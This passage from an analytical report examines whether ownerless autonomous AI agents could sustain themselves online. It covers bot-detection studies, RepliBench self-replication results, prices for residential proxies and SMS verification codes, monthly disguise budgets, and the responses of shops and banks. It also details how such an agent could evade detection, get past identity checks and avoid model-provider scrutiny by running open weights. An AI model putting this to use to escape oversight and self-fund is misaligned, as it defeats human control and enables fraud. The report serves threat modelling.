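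Two other studies reached similar results. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that no single trait was enough to identify them, but that request timing, connection details and behaviour together distinguished agents, crawlers and people without error. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) tested classifiers on a mock shopping site. They recognised all 24 human visits in the test set, and their only errors were confusing bots with agents.

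These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because so few people took part. If a detector makes no mistakes on 24 human visits, its true error rate could be as high as 12 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. *FP-Agent* tested its classifier on roughly 109 human runs, which lowers that upper limit to 2.7 per cent. An error rate of 2.7 per cent would still produce 27,000 false alarms in a million human sessions. The real uncertainty is greater, because each student contributed several runs and all the students came from one university.

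The agents in these studies mostly made little effort to hide, and a determined operator can do better. In a November 2026 stress test by Nilforushan and colleagues, a purpose-built agent reached pages in 89 per cent of trials on a third-party benchmark, 12 percentage points above the best published baseline. A university research team built the agent, so the result is better evidence of what skilled people can do than of what an agent could set up for itself.

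### Accounts, identity checks and computing power

Neither the Inria study nor *FP-Agent* tested phone verification, payment cards or identity documents. These are the account controls most likely to stop an agent with no owner, because they require things that software doesn't have by default. The form in the Inria study had fields for a name and some text, and the tasks in *FP-Agent* ended with a flight form, a shopping cart and a forum post.

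*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to testing them. It breaks self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running. It tests these with 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so on nine.

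The models could start servers at cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks and some other services must make, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance for an identity check. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, an even chance of at least one success in ten means

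$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.067$$

An agent can therefore reach the benchmark's halfway mark while failing 14 times out of 15. Failure has no consequences in a test, but a real service may ban the account and record the phone number or document. Suppose an agent passes a real check at this rate and each attempt costs 10 dollars in fresh contact details, an invented figure. An account then costs about 150 dollars on average. If it lasts four weeks, that is 37 dollars a week, more than the 32 dollars that the agent in the first section's example had left after paying for its model. If it lasts eight weeks, the cost falls to 19 dollars a week, which the agent can afford. At these prices, access to a service that accepts a funded wallet without an identity check could determine whether the agent can keep operating.

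Later models did better on the institute's self-replication evaluations, which included simplified know-your-customer checks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute put the best models' success rate at about 60 per cent, up from about 5 per cent in 2023. It still judged that models could not complete several such steps in a row in the real world undetected. Models have improved considerably since then, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence about what agents can't do now.

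These evaluations use simulated services in place of some real ones, and the results are most informative when an agent fails. An agent that can't pass a simplified identity check, given good tools and several tries, is unlikely to pass a real one. Success is less informative because a simulated bank has only the checks that its designers thought to include. It usually has no fraud team, no record of the address's past behaviour and no other banks to share information with, and it doesn't review the account a month later.

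A simulation can also make the agent's task harder than it would be in practice by confining the agent to one imitation service. On the real internet, an agent could look for a provider with weaker checks, buy an account that someone else had verified, or pay a person to complete the step. Researchers can't reasonably let an agent try forged documents on a real bank, so most evidence about live services has to come from legitimate use, criminal markets and incidents in which agents acted without permission.

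### Where this leaves the three arguments

The website tests suggest that making sites friendlier to agents would give an ownerless agent little that it couldn't already get when reading pages and submitting simple forms. Commercial and open-source agents got through most of the common defences in their default settings, on sites that had done nothing to accommodate agents. The main qualification is that an agent on a rented server may have to pay for a connection whose IP address doesn't look like a server's.

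The tests support substitution much less for accounts and computing power. Identity checks were still an obstacle for the models of early 2025, and the later improvement was on simplified versions of those checks. None of the tests measured how long an agent could keep an account at a real service, which the cost comparison in the previous section depends on.

The tests partly support the cover argument. The classifiers recognised software and the machines it ran on. For example, both the Inria team and *FP-Agent* recorded that ChatGPT Agent reports 13 processor cores. An ownerless copy of OpenClaw would therefore probably look much like a customer's copy, which is a premise of the cover argument. But because sites can tell one product from another, cover would mostly help ownerless agents that run the same popular software as other users. The experiments don't show whether sites actually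 relax their checks, because the researchers set the defences themselves.

Separating unsigned agents from human visitors looks technically possible, since the classifiers could do it, at least when they knew the software and it wasn't well disguised. But the defences that sites can use for free tended to stop agents that identified themselves and let others through. When *FP-Agent* turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and the researchers think its self-identification probably gave it away. In the Inria tests, ChatGPT Agent signed its requests and still got stuck at Turnstile, while several agents that didn't sign got through. A site owner who switches on a control against AI bots presumably wants to block the ones that announce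 themselves. But as long as sites use these controls that way, an honest agent has a reason to stop identifying itself, and the anonymous traffic in which an ownerless agent could hide will include many legitimate agents.

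## What it already costs to pass as a human online

An agent on a rented server can use a home internet address for a few dollars a gigabyte. The phone verification code needed to open an account on a large platform usually costs less than a dollar. Fraudsters were buying both long before websites welcomed agents, and researchers, police and technology companies have published enough about these markets to allow a rough estimate of the monthly cost of passing as a human. The substitution argument holds only if that cost is low and an agent can pay it without a human's help.

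### Home connections for rent

A residential proxy company needs home internet connections to carry its customers' traffic. Some households agree to share theirs. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes apps that offer a reward or a little money for unused bandwidth. Other households bought a cheap TV box with proxy software already on it, or installed an app without knowing what it contained. The security company Spur found proxy components in 42 per cent of the apps for LG's smart TVs and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's, according to *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026), by the cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity.

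The supply of proxy connections is large, though nobody can count it precisely. Google (2026) put one network, NetNut, at 2 million devices or more. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, reports a campaign group's much higher figure for the United States alone. Adding up the networks would overstate the total because they share devices. KrebsOnSecurity's *Want to Rent an Internet Address at the White House?* (2026) reports that the security firm Layer3 Intel found 28 separate proxy services that could send traffic out through the White House's network, all of it from the same six addresses. The firm came across these addresses by chance when it asked the services for random ones.

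Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* gives a typical price of about $3 a gigabyte for residential proxy traffic. If a web page takes 2.5 megabytes, that is less than a cent a page. Benjamin Brundage of the proxy-tracking company Synthient told KrebsOnSecurity that some resellers charge as little as 60 cents a gigabyte.

Individual addresses don't last long. A security briefing from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) summarises attack data in which about 39 per cent of malicious sessions came from home addresses, most of them active for less than a month. The briefing is second-hand, so the figure is only a rough guide. The turnover makes it hard for websites to keep lists of bad addresses up to date, and it has little effect on the proxy customer, because the proxy company supplies another address. Changing addresses is more of a problem for someone who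 uses the same account for months. A marketplace, for example, may question a seller who appears to change cities every few weeks.

A site could try to block all traffic from known proxies, but some commercial agents also use home IP addresses, so it would lose legitimate customers.

### Phone numbers and bulk accounts

Many platforms text a code to a phone number at sign-up and assume that whoever types it in has the phone. Sellers with racks of SIM cards receive these codes and pass them on to buyers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these sellers' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The averages below are for the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

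| Country of the number | Average price of a code (US dollars) | Platform | Average price of a code (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.93 | WhatsApp | 1.02 |
| Australia | 3.24 | Telegram | 0.89 |
| United States | 0.26 | Amazon | 0.12 |
| United Kingdom | 0.10 | X | 0.10 |
| Russia | 0.08 | Shopify | 0.08 |

A single typical price is harder to give, because prices vary so much between countries and platforms that the answer depends on how one averages them. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index website puts it at around 50 cents, while The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the same research, puts it below 30 cents.

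Many of the codes don't work. The Cambridge researchers succeeded in verifying American Facebook accounts 21 per cent of the time with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers, which companies buy in bulk for business use, are cheap, but platforms have learned to recognise and refuse them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If the buyer has to pay for failures, at 50 cents an attempt, a working code costs about 2.40 dollars from a seller with a 21 per cent success rate and 56 cents from one with a 90 per cent rate. A failed attempt can also lead a platform to ban the address it came from, according to Anton Dek, who co-led the research.

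Verifications are unlikely to run out, since sellers keep millions in stock for Britain and the United States. A police operation in October 2025 suggests that supplying them takes little equipment. In *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*, the Latvian State Police say they seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and estimate that customers had used the service to create about 50 million accounts. That is 1,250 accounts for every card seized. The service covered more than 160 platforms, so either each card opened several accounts on the same platform or, more likely, the operators had replaced many cards over the years.

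The buyer of a code doesn't usually keep the number, though, and may have no way to receive a second code if the platform sends one six weeks later. These prices cover only opening an account, which can become much less useful if the service verifies its users again.

### Altered browsers and hijacked accounts

Ten accounts opened from the same browser can look like one visitor, and a site that catches one of them can then ban all ten. Fraudsters use anti-detect browsers largely to avoid this. If each account has a 10 per cent chance of removal in a given week, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten in the same week is one in ten billion. If the site can link them, that chance may be as high as 10 per cent. A fraudster can recover from losing ten accounts at once, but an agent whose server and income depend on those accounts may not. Altering the browser also doesn't guarantee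 that a site will see the accounts as separate visitors, and some of the stealth features in the Inria tests made agents easier to recognise.

Password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts, is a common way to hijack accounts. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google saw over 550 threat groups use the IPIDEA proxy network in a single week of January 2026, and that their activities included password spraying.

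Stronger logins stop much of this. Experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* said that verification checks and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login such as a code from the owner's phone, can dramatically reduce unauthorised access. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published their views without endorsing them. The easiest accounts to take over are therefore those with weak protection, and these are less likely to be with a bank or marketplace that requires stronger logins.

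A hijacked account also has an owner who may want it back, and who will probably complain after finding strange messages or purchases. Only the buyer of a bulk-registered account would complain about losing it. An ownerless agent would do best with an account whose owner has abandoned it or died.

### A month's budget

The budget below is for an agent that maintains ten accounts across email, publishing sites and shops and uses 2 gigabytes of data a month on each. It uses published prices for bandwidth and phone codes and assumes that 90 per cent of the codes work. The amount of data and the prices of the anti-detect browser and rented processors are also assumptions.

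| Item | Basis | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| Home connection | 20 gigabytes at 3 dollars | 60 |
| Phone codes | 10 accounts at 50 cents an attempt | 6 |
| Anti-detect browser | Assumed subscription | 50 |
| **Disguise, total** | | **116** |
| Model through a paid service | About 1 dollar an hour, MiniMax's figure for its M2.5 model | 720 |
| Model on rented hardware | 8 processors at an assumed 2 dollars an hour each | 11,520 |

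Passing as a human costs an agent about a sixth as much as paying for a model by the request, and about 1 per cent as much as renting hardware to run a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The hardware is expensive because the agent has to rent enough memory to hold about a terabyte of weights, even if it uses the processors only part of the time. One server could run many copies of the agent, so renting it makes more sense for a population of agents than for one.

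The disguise is cheap compared with computing, but it may not be cheap compared with what the agent has left over. The agent in the first section's example earned 200 dollars a week and spent 168 on its model, which leaves 137 dollars over a 30-day month. After paying 116 for a disguise, it has about 20. If it found bandwidth at 60 cents a gigabyte and used free software to alter its browser, the disguise would cost 18 dollars and leave it with about 120. A website that lets agents in openly would therefore make a big difference to an agent paying 116 dollars for its disguise, but very little to one paying 18.

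The budget also assumes that every account lasts the month. If accounts last $L$ days on average, the monthly cost of the disguise is

$$D = F + n\,\frac{30}{L}\cdot\frac{v}{s}$$

Here $F$ is the 110 dollars for the connection and the browser, $n$ is the number of accounts, $v$ is the price of a code and $s$ is the share of codes that work. The table uses the two success rates from the Cambridge test and an assumed 15 minutes of the agent's time for each attempt to open an account.

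| Average life of an account | 90% of codes work | 21% of codes work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 116 dollars, 3 hours | 134 dollars, 12 hours |
| 7 days | 134 dollars, 12 hours | 212 dollars, 51 hours |
| 1 day | 277 dollars, 83 hours | 824 dollars, 357 hours |

With $137 to spend, the agent can barely afford to replace its accounts every week, and only if it has a good supplier. If the accounts last a day and most verification codes fail, passing as a human costs more than the model, and the agent spends half the month opening accounts.

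These figures probably understate the cost of losing an account for an agent that sells things. A new seller has no reviews, and a marketplace that bans an account may keep the money in it. An account that lasts a week might never receive its first payment. For an agent that posts spam, the cost of losing an account is much closer to the price of another phone code.

### Could an agent buy these things itself?

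An ownerless agent has no bank account or legal identity, but it could still rent a home connection. According to Bitsight, many proxy services ask for no customer information and accept cryptocurrency that investigators can't trace. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that two of the largest companies do hold video calls with all their customers and forbid resale. But nearly all the lesser-known services resell each other's bandwidth, so an agent that fails a strict company's check can rent from many others.

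Paying for phone codes may be harder. The University of Cambridge notes that the sellers often use Russian and Chinese payment systems, which an agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet might not be able to use. The Latvian State Police seized 266,000 euros in cryptocurrency and 431,000 in bank accounts, which suggests that customers may have been able to pay either way.

The agent wouldn't need criminal contacts. The sellers trade openly on the web, and the larger ones take bulk orders and have customer support. An agent that can use an ordinary online shop could probably use these. Choosing a reliable seller would be harder. A fraudster can ask other fraudsters which seller delivers, while an agent on its own may have to find out by losing money, and it can't sue. In the Cambridge test, the choice of seller alone changed the cost of a working code more than fourfold.

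An agent's model provider could be a bigger obstacle than any of the sellers. A website that the agent visits through a proxy receives traffic that appears to come from an ordinary household, but the company that runs the model receives the agent's instructions, including those about fake accounts, and could refuse them or close the agent's access. The agent can avoid this scrutiny by running its own copy of an open-weight model, but it would then have to pay something like the $11,520 for hardware or use a smaller model that may be worse at these tasks.

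These markets would accept an agent's money, but that doesn't show that an agent could run the whole operation unaided for months. The human customers who keep the markets in business notice when a supplier has become unreliable and put in more money after a loss.

### What takedowns change

Companies and police acted against proxy networks repeatedly in 2026. Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports that Google acted in January to remove IPIDEA's domains, including those that controlled compromised devices. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the infrastructure behind four botnets that together had hijacked more than 3 million routers, cameras and other devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity. At least one of the four also relayed other people's traffic.

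NetNut followed in July. The FBI seized hundreds of its domains, and Google disabled accounts that the network used to control devices. NetNut belonged to the publicly traded company Alarum Technologies, whose lawyer told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that it would cooperate fully with investigators. In November, Google and its partners shut down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) says the shutdown probably also cut XCPE's operators off from over 10 million other devices.

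The industry has so far absorbed these losses. After the action against IPIDEA, Google said that the industry appeared to be expanding rapidly and that its providers overlapped considerably (quoted in Fisher, 2026, *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network*). By July, Google had seen operators whose networks had shrunk buy capacity from competitors and continue as resellers. In November, Google still described the illicit market as resilient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*.

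Gavin Reid, head of security at HUMAN Security, which took part in the November operation, is more hopeful. He argues in Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) that joint action makes these networks more expensive to run and weakens the incentive to run them. Both accounts could be right. An operator that has to buy capacity from a rival earns less, but its customers may not pay more if dozens of other services compete for them. Brundage's figure of 60 cents a gigabyte appeared two days after the XCPE takedown was announced, so cheap bandwidth had survived the earlier actions, but it was too soon to judge the effect of the latest one. A single low price also can't show what bandwidth would have cost if Google had done nothing.

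A price increase would hurt some agents far more than others. If the price of bandwidth tripled, the disguise in the budget would go from 116 to 236 dollars, and the agent with 137 dollars to spend could no longer afford it. For the agent paying 60 cents a gigabyte, costs would rise from 18 to 42 dollars, and it could continue. A takedown can also hurt an agent without changing prices. The agent may lose prepaid credit, all its accounts suddenly connect from new places, and it has to find another seller before the services it depends on lock it out.

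Enforcement against SIM farms affects a smaller part of the budget. Doubling the price of phone codes adds about 6 dollars a month if the accounts last, but over 700 in the worst case in the table. In the month before national elections, the average price of a code rose by 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, which the Cambridge researchers attribute to demand from influence campaigns. Laws can also remove some of the supply. By September 2025, after Russia banned third-party account registration, sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the researchers expect to use the index to measure its effect.

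### Where a disguise stops working

Verification codes cost many times more in Japan and Australia than in Britain or the United States. The researchers attribute this to the price of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. The two causes are hard to separate, but the comparison suggests that a document check can make it more expensive to pass as a human, even when the phone company carries out the check instead of the website.

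That protection is easy to avoid on a platform that accepts foreign numbers. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about American politics, and most readers won't know where the account came from. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number to other users, so anyone who wants to look local has to buy a local number, which is partly why codes for those apps cost more.

Services therefore differ less by industry than by what they ask for:

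| What the service asks for | What getting past it involves | Prospects for an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| A connection that looks ordinary | Under a cent a page for proxy bandwidth | Good |
| A phone code from any country | Often 8 to 12 cents, plus failed attempts | Good at first, worse if the service sends another code later |
| A phone code from a particular country | Up to about 5 dollars on average | Fair, and expensive if accounts don't last |
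| Identity documents | A stolen or borrowed identity, or an account that has already passed | Doubtful, and dependent on the account's real owner not noticing |
| A live check, such as a video call | A person willing to appear, or a convincing imitation | Poor without human help |

The same company can appear in several rows. A code for Amazon costs 12 cents on average, but it only passes the phone check, and a seller may still be asked for identity documents. The Cambridge index also covers cryptocurrency exchanges and cash apps, where opening an account with a phone code may be much easier than withdrawing money from it. The cheap accounts are mostly good for reading, posting and shopping, and an agent that has to pay its own way is likely to need some of the more expensive ones.

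Substitution is therefore a strong argument for the first two rows. A site that stops blocking agents from its public pages, or drops a phone check that costs 12 cents to defeat, saves a competent ownerless agent very little. The argument is much weaker for the last two rows, because the existing routes are unreliable or require a human accomplice. If a service in those rows began to admit agents without documents, it would give them access they couldn't easily buy.

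The agent with the 18-dollar disguise has about 120 dollars a month to spare. It could therefore spend up to about 360 dollars on getting past a document check if the account works for three months, but only about 28 dollars if the service repeats the check after a week and removes the account.

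## What websites record about agent traffic and how they respond

An ownerless agent could blend in with customers' agents without disguising itself if websites had become more lenient toward unidentified automation since those agents arrived. Companies that filter traffic for websites publish counts of the automation they recognise, and in the autumn of 2026 several shops and banks announced which agents they would refuse. According to the counts, sites let a lot of automation read their pages. But some of the largest sites became stricter where an agent could spend or move money.

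### What the traffic counts include

Automated programs generated 53 per cent of web traffic in 2025, with "bad bots" accounting for 40 per cent of all traffic, according to Shadow AI Watch's summary of an annual report by the security company Thales. Automated traffic includes search crawlers, price scrapers and bots that guess passwords, so the 53 per cent figure is a poor measure of how many visitors are AI agents.

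It is more useful for checking whether harmless agents have lowered the abusive share of automated traffic. If both figures are shares of all traffic, bad bots made up about 75 per cent of automated traffic in 2025. *FP-Agent* cites 37 per cent as the malicious share of bot traffic in 2024, but that figure may be a share of all traffic. If so, bad bots made up about 73 per cent of automated traffic that year, and customers' agents had not noticeably lowered the abusive share across the web by the end of 2025, though they could have done so on particular pages.

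DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), which counts AI traffic separately, records 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026 across more than 400 large firms, or about 134 million a day. At one of these firms, AI agents made up 9.75 per cent of traffic over 30 days, though other firms may have had far less. But DataDome uses "agent" much more loosely than this report does, and includes crawlers that do not perform tasks such as filling a shopping basket or opening an account. In February, nearly a quarter of the traffic from the leading AI agents came from Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects pages to train AI models, and another 14.3 per cent came from a Meta crawler that improves AI search.

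Shopping agents make up a much smaller part of the traffic. On Black Friday 2025, Akamai recorded nearly 4 million agent requests across its American commerce customers. Akamai says that in December, AI bot traffic of all kinds across its customers grew by 185 million requests a day while agent traffic fell, which it found odd. Shoppers may have needed less help after the holidays, but the count would also fall if agents kept visiting and became harder to recognise.

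Thales, DataDome, Akamai and Cloudflare all sell bot detection, so they benefit when automated traffic looks large or dangerous. Their counts are still the best available, because few others see traffic to so many sites.

### Agents that don't announce themselves

These counts miss many agents that don't identify themselves. Brent Maynard, who works on security strategy at Akamai, gives two assistants from 2026 as examples: Meta's Muse and a rival called Instinct. Muse uses a browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and Instinct operates a cloud desktop with the user's stored passwords and payment details. Each looks like an ordinary browser to a website, although its behaviour may suggest that a program is controlling it. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, is similar. Srinivasan explains that Amazon's main complaint about Comet is that it identifies itself as standard Chrome.

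According to Maynard, OpenAI's assistants, called dots, sign their requests when they work from OpenAI's cloud but not when they work through the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their own computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. A site that blocks a signed dot may therefore see the same assistant return unsigned, probably from a home IP address. The site then can't identify the agent and hasn't kept it out. The block has also added a legitimate agent to the unsigned traffic, while the separation argument requires legitimate agents to leave it.

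DataDome says that 80 per cent of AI agents don't properly identify themselves. That figure may refer to products rather than visits, and one popular product can make more visits than a hundred obscure ones, so multiplying the counts of declared agents by five wouldn't reliably estimate total agent traffic.

An agent is even harder to notice once it has signed in as a customer. PYMNTS's *Muse and Instinct are coming. Is your business ready for personal assistants?*, an announcement aimed at businesses, explains that the agent's requests come from the customer's account and have the same permissions as the customer's own. The service may notice the agent only when it behaves strangely. The announcement describes a reported case in which a user asked Instinct to find a table through Resy, a restaurant booking service. The agent checked every ten minutes, then every 0.4 seconds around the time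 new reservations appeared, and made roughly 200 requests an hour. At the faster rate, 200 requests take only 80 seconds, so the account would have looked normal for most of the hour. Resy deactivated the account and cancelled the user's future reservations.

The customer who was punished had bookings to lose. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. An ownerless agent with an easily replaced account has less to lose, and it could avoid attention by checking at a steady ten-minute interval.

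Cloudflare responds to such agents by examining behaviour throughout a visit, using a system called Precursor. Lee and Elmore report that Precursor made 206 million evaluations on 73,438 sites in 24 hours, or about 2,800 per site. They found that suspicious behaviour often begins mid-session, so a single check at the start would miss it. One visit may produce several evaluations, so the total can't be converted into a number of agents. Still, tens of thousands of sites were adding a check at a time when, according to the cover argument, they would be dropping some.

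### Borrowed names

Some bots pose as well-known agents. A request to a website normally includes the name of the software that sent it, but the software can give any name. DataDome found 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as Meta-ExternalAgent and 7.9 million falsely labeled as ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches pages for its users. These counts are from February 2026, according to a chart caption.

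Fake requests were a small share of the traffic under each of these agents' names. If half of the 7.9 billion requests arrived in February, Meta-ExternalAgent made very roughly 980 million of them, and about 1.7 per cent of the requests under its name were fake. The share was about 1 per cent for ChatGPT-User and nearly 2.4 per cent for PerplexityBot, the highest of the group. DataDome's description of the trusted names as "being actively used as cover" is still fair.

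The true rates may be higher, since DataDome can count only the fakes it catches. A false name is fairly easy to catch when the real company publishes the network addresses its agent uses. Imitations of agents that don't identify themselves are much harder to count, because there is no name to check. DataDome's figures also don't show who sent the fakes or whether any came from an ownerless agent. Most of the fakes probably came from scrapers whose operators wanted to collect pages.

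DataDome's threat research team also sent requests under false AI agent names to roughly 700,000 of the world's most visited websites, and most returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. This seems to show that sites let impostors in, and DataDome concludes that for most sites a false name is "effectively a free pass".

The status code shows only that a site served a page, not that the visitor could sign in, open an account or pay. Some sites send the same code with a page that contains a CAPTCHA. DataDome adds that the sites gave no sign of treating these requests differently from human traffic. If so, the false name gained the visitor nothing, because the same program could have claimed to be Chrome and received the same page. To show that a false name helps a program get in, the researchers would have had to find sites that refused the program when it was unnamed and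 admitted it under a trusted name. The result is better evidence that public pages are open to almost anybody, which is consistent with the low price of reading them through a proxy.

### Watching without blocking

The strongest sign that websites are lenient comes from Akamai's customers. Maynard reports that commerce firms received 47.9 per cent of the AI bot traffic on Akamai's network between July and December 2025. These firms set more than 90 per cent of that traffic to be monitored only, and allowed about three quarters of the rest without restriction. At most two or three of every 100 requests therefore met any limit aimed at AI bots.

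That is permissive, but it isn't evidence that the firms relaxed their controls, because we don't know how much they blocked before agents arrived. Monitoring was already the normal first step by November 2025, when Akamai (2025) said its customers monitored bots more than 90 per cent of the time before imposing harsher controls, to find out which bots were helpful. A firm that is still monitoring bots may not have decided to let them stay.

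The 90 per cent is also a share of activity, not of firms. Akamai says that a permissive stance is one of the strongest attractions for AI bots, which move on when access is difficult. Permissive shops therefore receive more traffic and count for more in the total. Suppose nine shops block AI bots and receive 10 requests each before the bots leave, while a tenth only monitors them and receives 1,000. Monitored requests then make up 92 per cent of AI bot activity, even though nine of the ten shops block AI bots.

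A shop that monitors AI bots may still keep its other defences, so a program that reads the catalogue freely may meet a CAPTCHA at sign-up and a fraud check at payment. Maynard writes that shoppers complain about agents failing to complete purchases, usually because ordinary bot controls have classified the agent as automated. There would be fewer such complaints if shops had dropped those controls to please customers who use agents.

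### The refusals of autumn 2026

Meta launched its AI agent Muse on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the service, Meta declined, and Amazon started blocking the agent on 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who used Muse saw pop-up notices that the agent violated Amazon's terms. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that applications that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

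Business Standard's *Why AI agents need an identity layer to act safely* adds that Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta replied that it keeps the details in secure storage and that Muse can't see them. Amazon had recognised Muse even though the agent didn't identify itself. This agrees with the laboratory tests, in which popular software was easy to recognise in its ordinary form, but it doesn't show that Amazon could recognise a previously unseen agent.

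Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court threw it out in August. Under30CEO's *Agentic Commerce Fight* reports that the court held that, under federal anti-hacking law, the person instructing the agent, not the company supplying it, is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The court refused a rehearing on 10 September. Amazon has filed an amended complaint, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which relays reporting by The Verge. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved in early November.

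Amazon can still bring claims based on its terms of service, which the pop-ups cite. But both the ruling and the terms rest on the assumption that a customer is behind the agent. An ownerless agent has no user whose instructions could make its visit legitimate, so the ruling gives it no obvious protection. It also has no user who would worry about breaking a contract, so Amazon would have to rely on detecting and blocking it.

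Other companies restrict agents for different reasons. UA.News reports that Yelp gives agents access only under a paid data licence and that Delta doesn't let them book flights. Engadget reports that eBay's user agreement forbids agents from buying on someone's behalf without eBay's permission. Since 15 September, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains, which site owners can change, have blocked agents and AI training bots on pages with advertisements while still allowing search crawlers. This makes even reading harder for an agent that Cloudflare recognises, which supports the prediction that sites would become stricter. But the setting seems designed to protect advertising income, and it won't affect an agent that passes as human.

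Shopify opened its network of shops to agents, and Meta has agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let its agent Muse buy from them. Meta's agreements don't cover agents that it doesn't run. Walmart's general human-verification checks stopped Muse despite the agreement, although Walmart says it didn't intend this.

### What the banks refused

Banks announced limits on outside AI agents in October. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts, and a spokesperson later confirmed that it was blocking them, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describes the limits at other institutions. Those limits differ in detail, but all are stricter about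 moving money out of an account than about reading it.

| Institution | What it refuses | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Outside agents that log in with a customer's password, send money or pay bills | Reading some data through approved data-sharing services |
| Citi | Outside agents that log in or make transactions | Limited reading through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents, including Muse | Planned connections for checking balances and doing research |
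| Bank of America | Money leaving an account without a person's approval | Restricted access, with work under way on approvals |

Approved services are of limited use to an ownerless agent. They require an existing account whose holder has agreed to share its data. The agent would have to inherit or hijack such an account, and then it could read the balance but not spend it to pay for a server. It could still do harm by acting elsewhere on what it learns.

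On 22 October, Axios reported that large banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills said that most of the agents were following instructions from customers who had given them a password. A few seemed to have acted without permission, for example by phoning a bank with a complaint the account holder hadn't approved. Reuters then confirmed that major banks were blocking agents, citing two people familiar with the matter. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

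A senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble distinguishing an agent that a customer authorised from one that has gone rogue (Mother Jones, *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents*, 2026). Yet a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' passwords. The two statements are compatible, because recognising software is easier than finding out whose instructions it is following. Maynard describes a tester who planted instructions in an email and watched Instinct follow them. An agent manipulated this way still has the customer's password and works in the customer's session, but acts on someone else's instructions.

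An ownerless agent using a dead customer's account could look much the same. The banks' situation is therefore close to the one in the cover argument, where legitimate and unaccountable agents show the same signs, but the banks responded by refusing both. A bank can lose far more money by letting in the wrong agent than by annoying a customer, so blocking sessions flagged as automated can be justified even when most flagged sessions aren't abusive (the base-rate example gave the arithmetic).

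The number of attempts was still small. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* quotes his explanation that few people use agents that way in their financial lives. His figure leaves out any agent that Schwab failed to recognise. With so few attempts, Schwab could refuse agents without upsetting many customers. Refusing them would be harder if thousands of customers complained every day.

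Even with these refusals, legitimate agent traffic could give ownerless agents some weaker cover. A bank that once treated every automated login as a sign of theft might have frozen the account and phoned the customer. Now that many automated logins come from customers' own assistants, it may block the transaction and leave the account open. An ownerless agent still couldn't move the money, but it might keep the account for longer. This is a guess, because the reports describe blocked logins and transactions but not what happened to the accounts afterwards.

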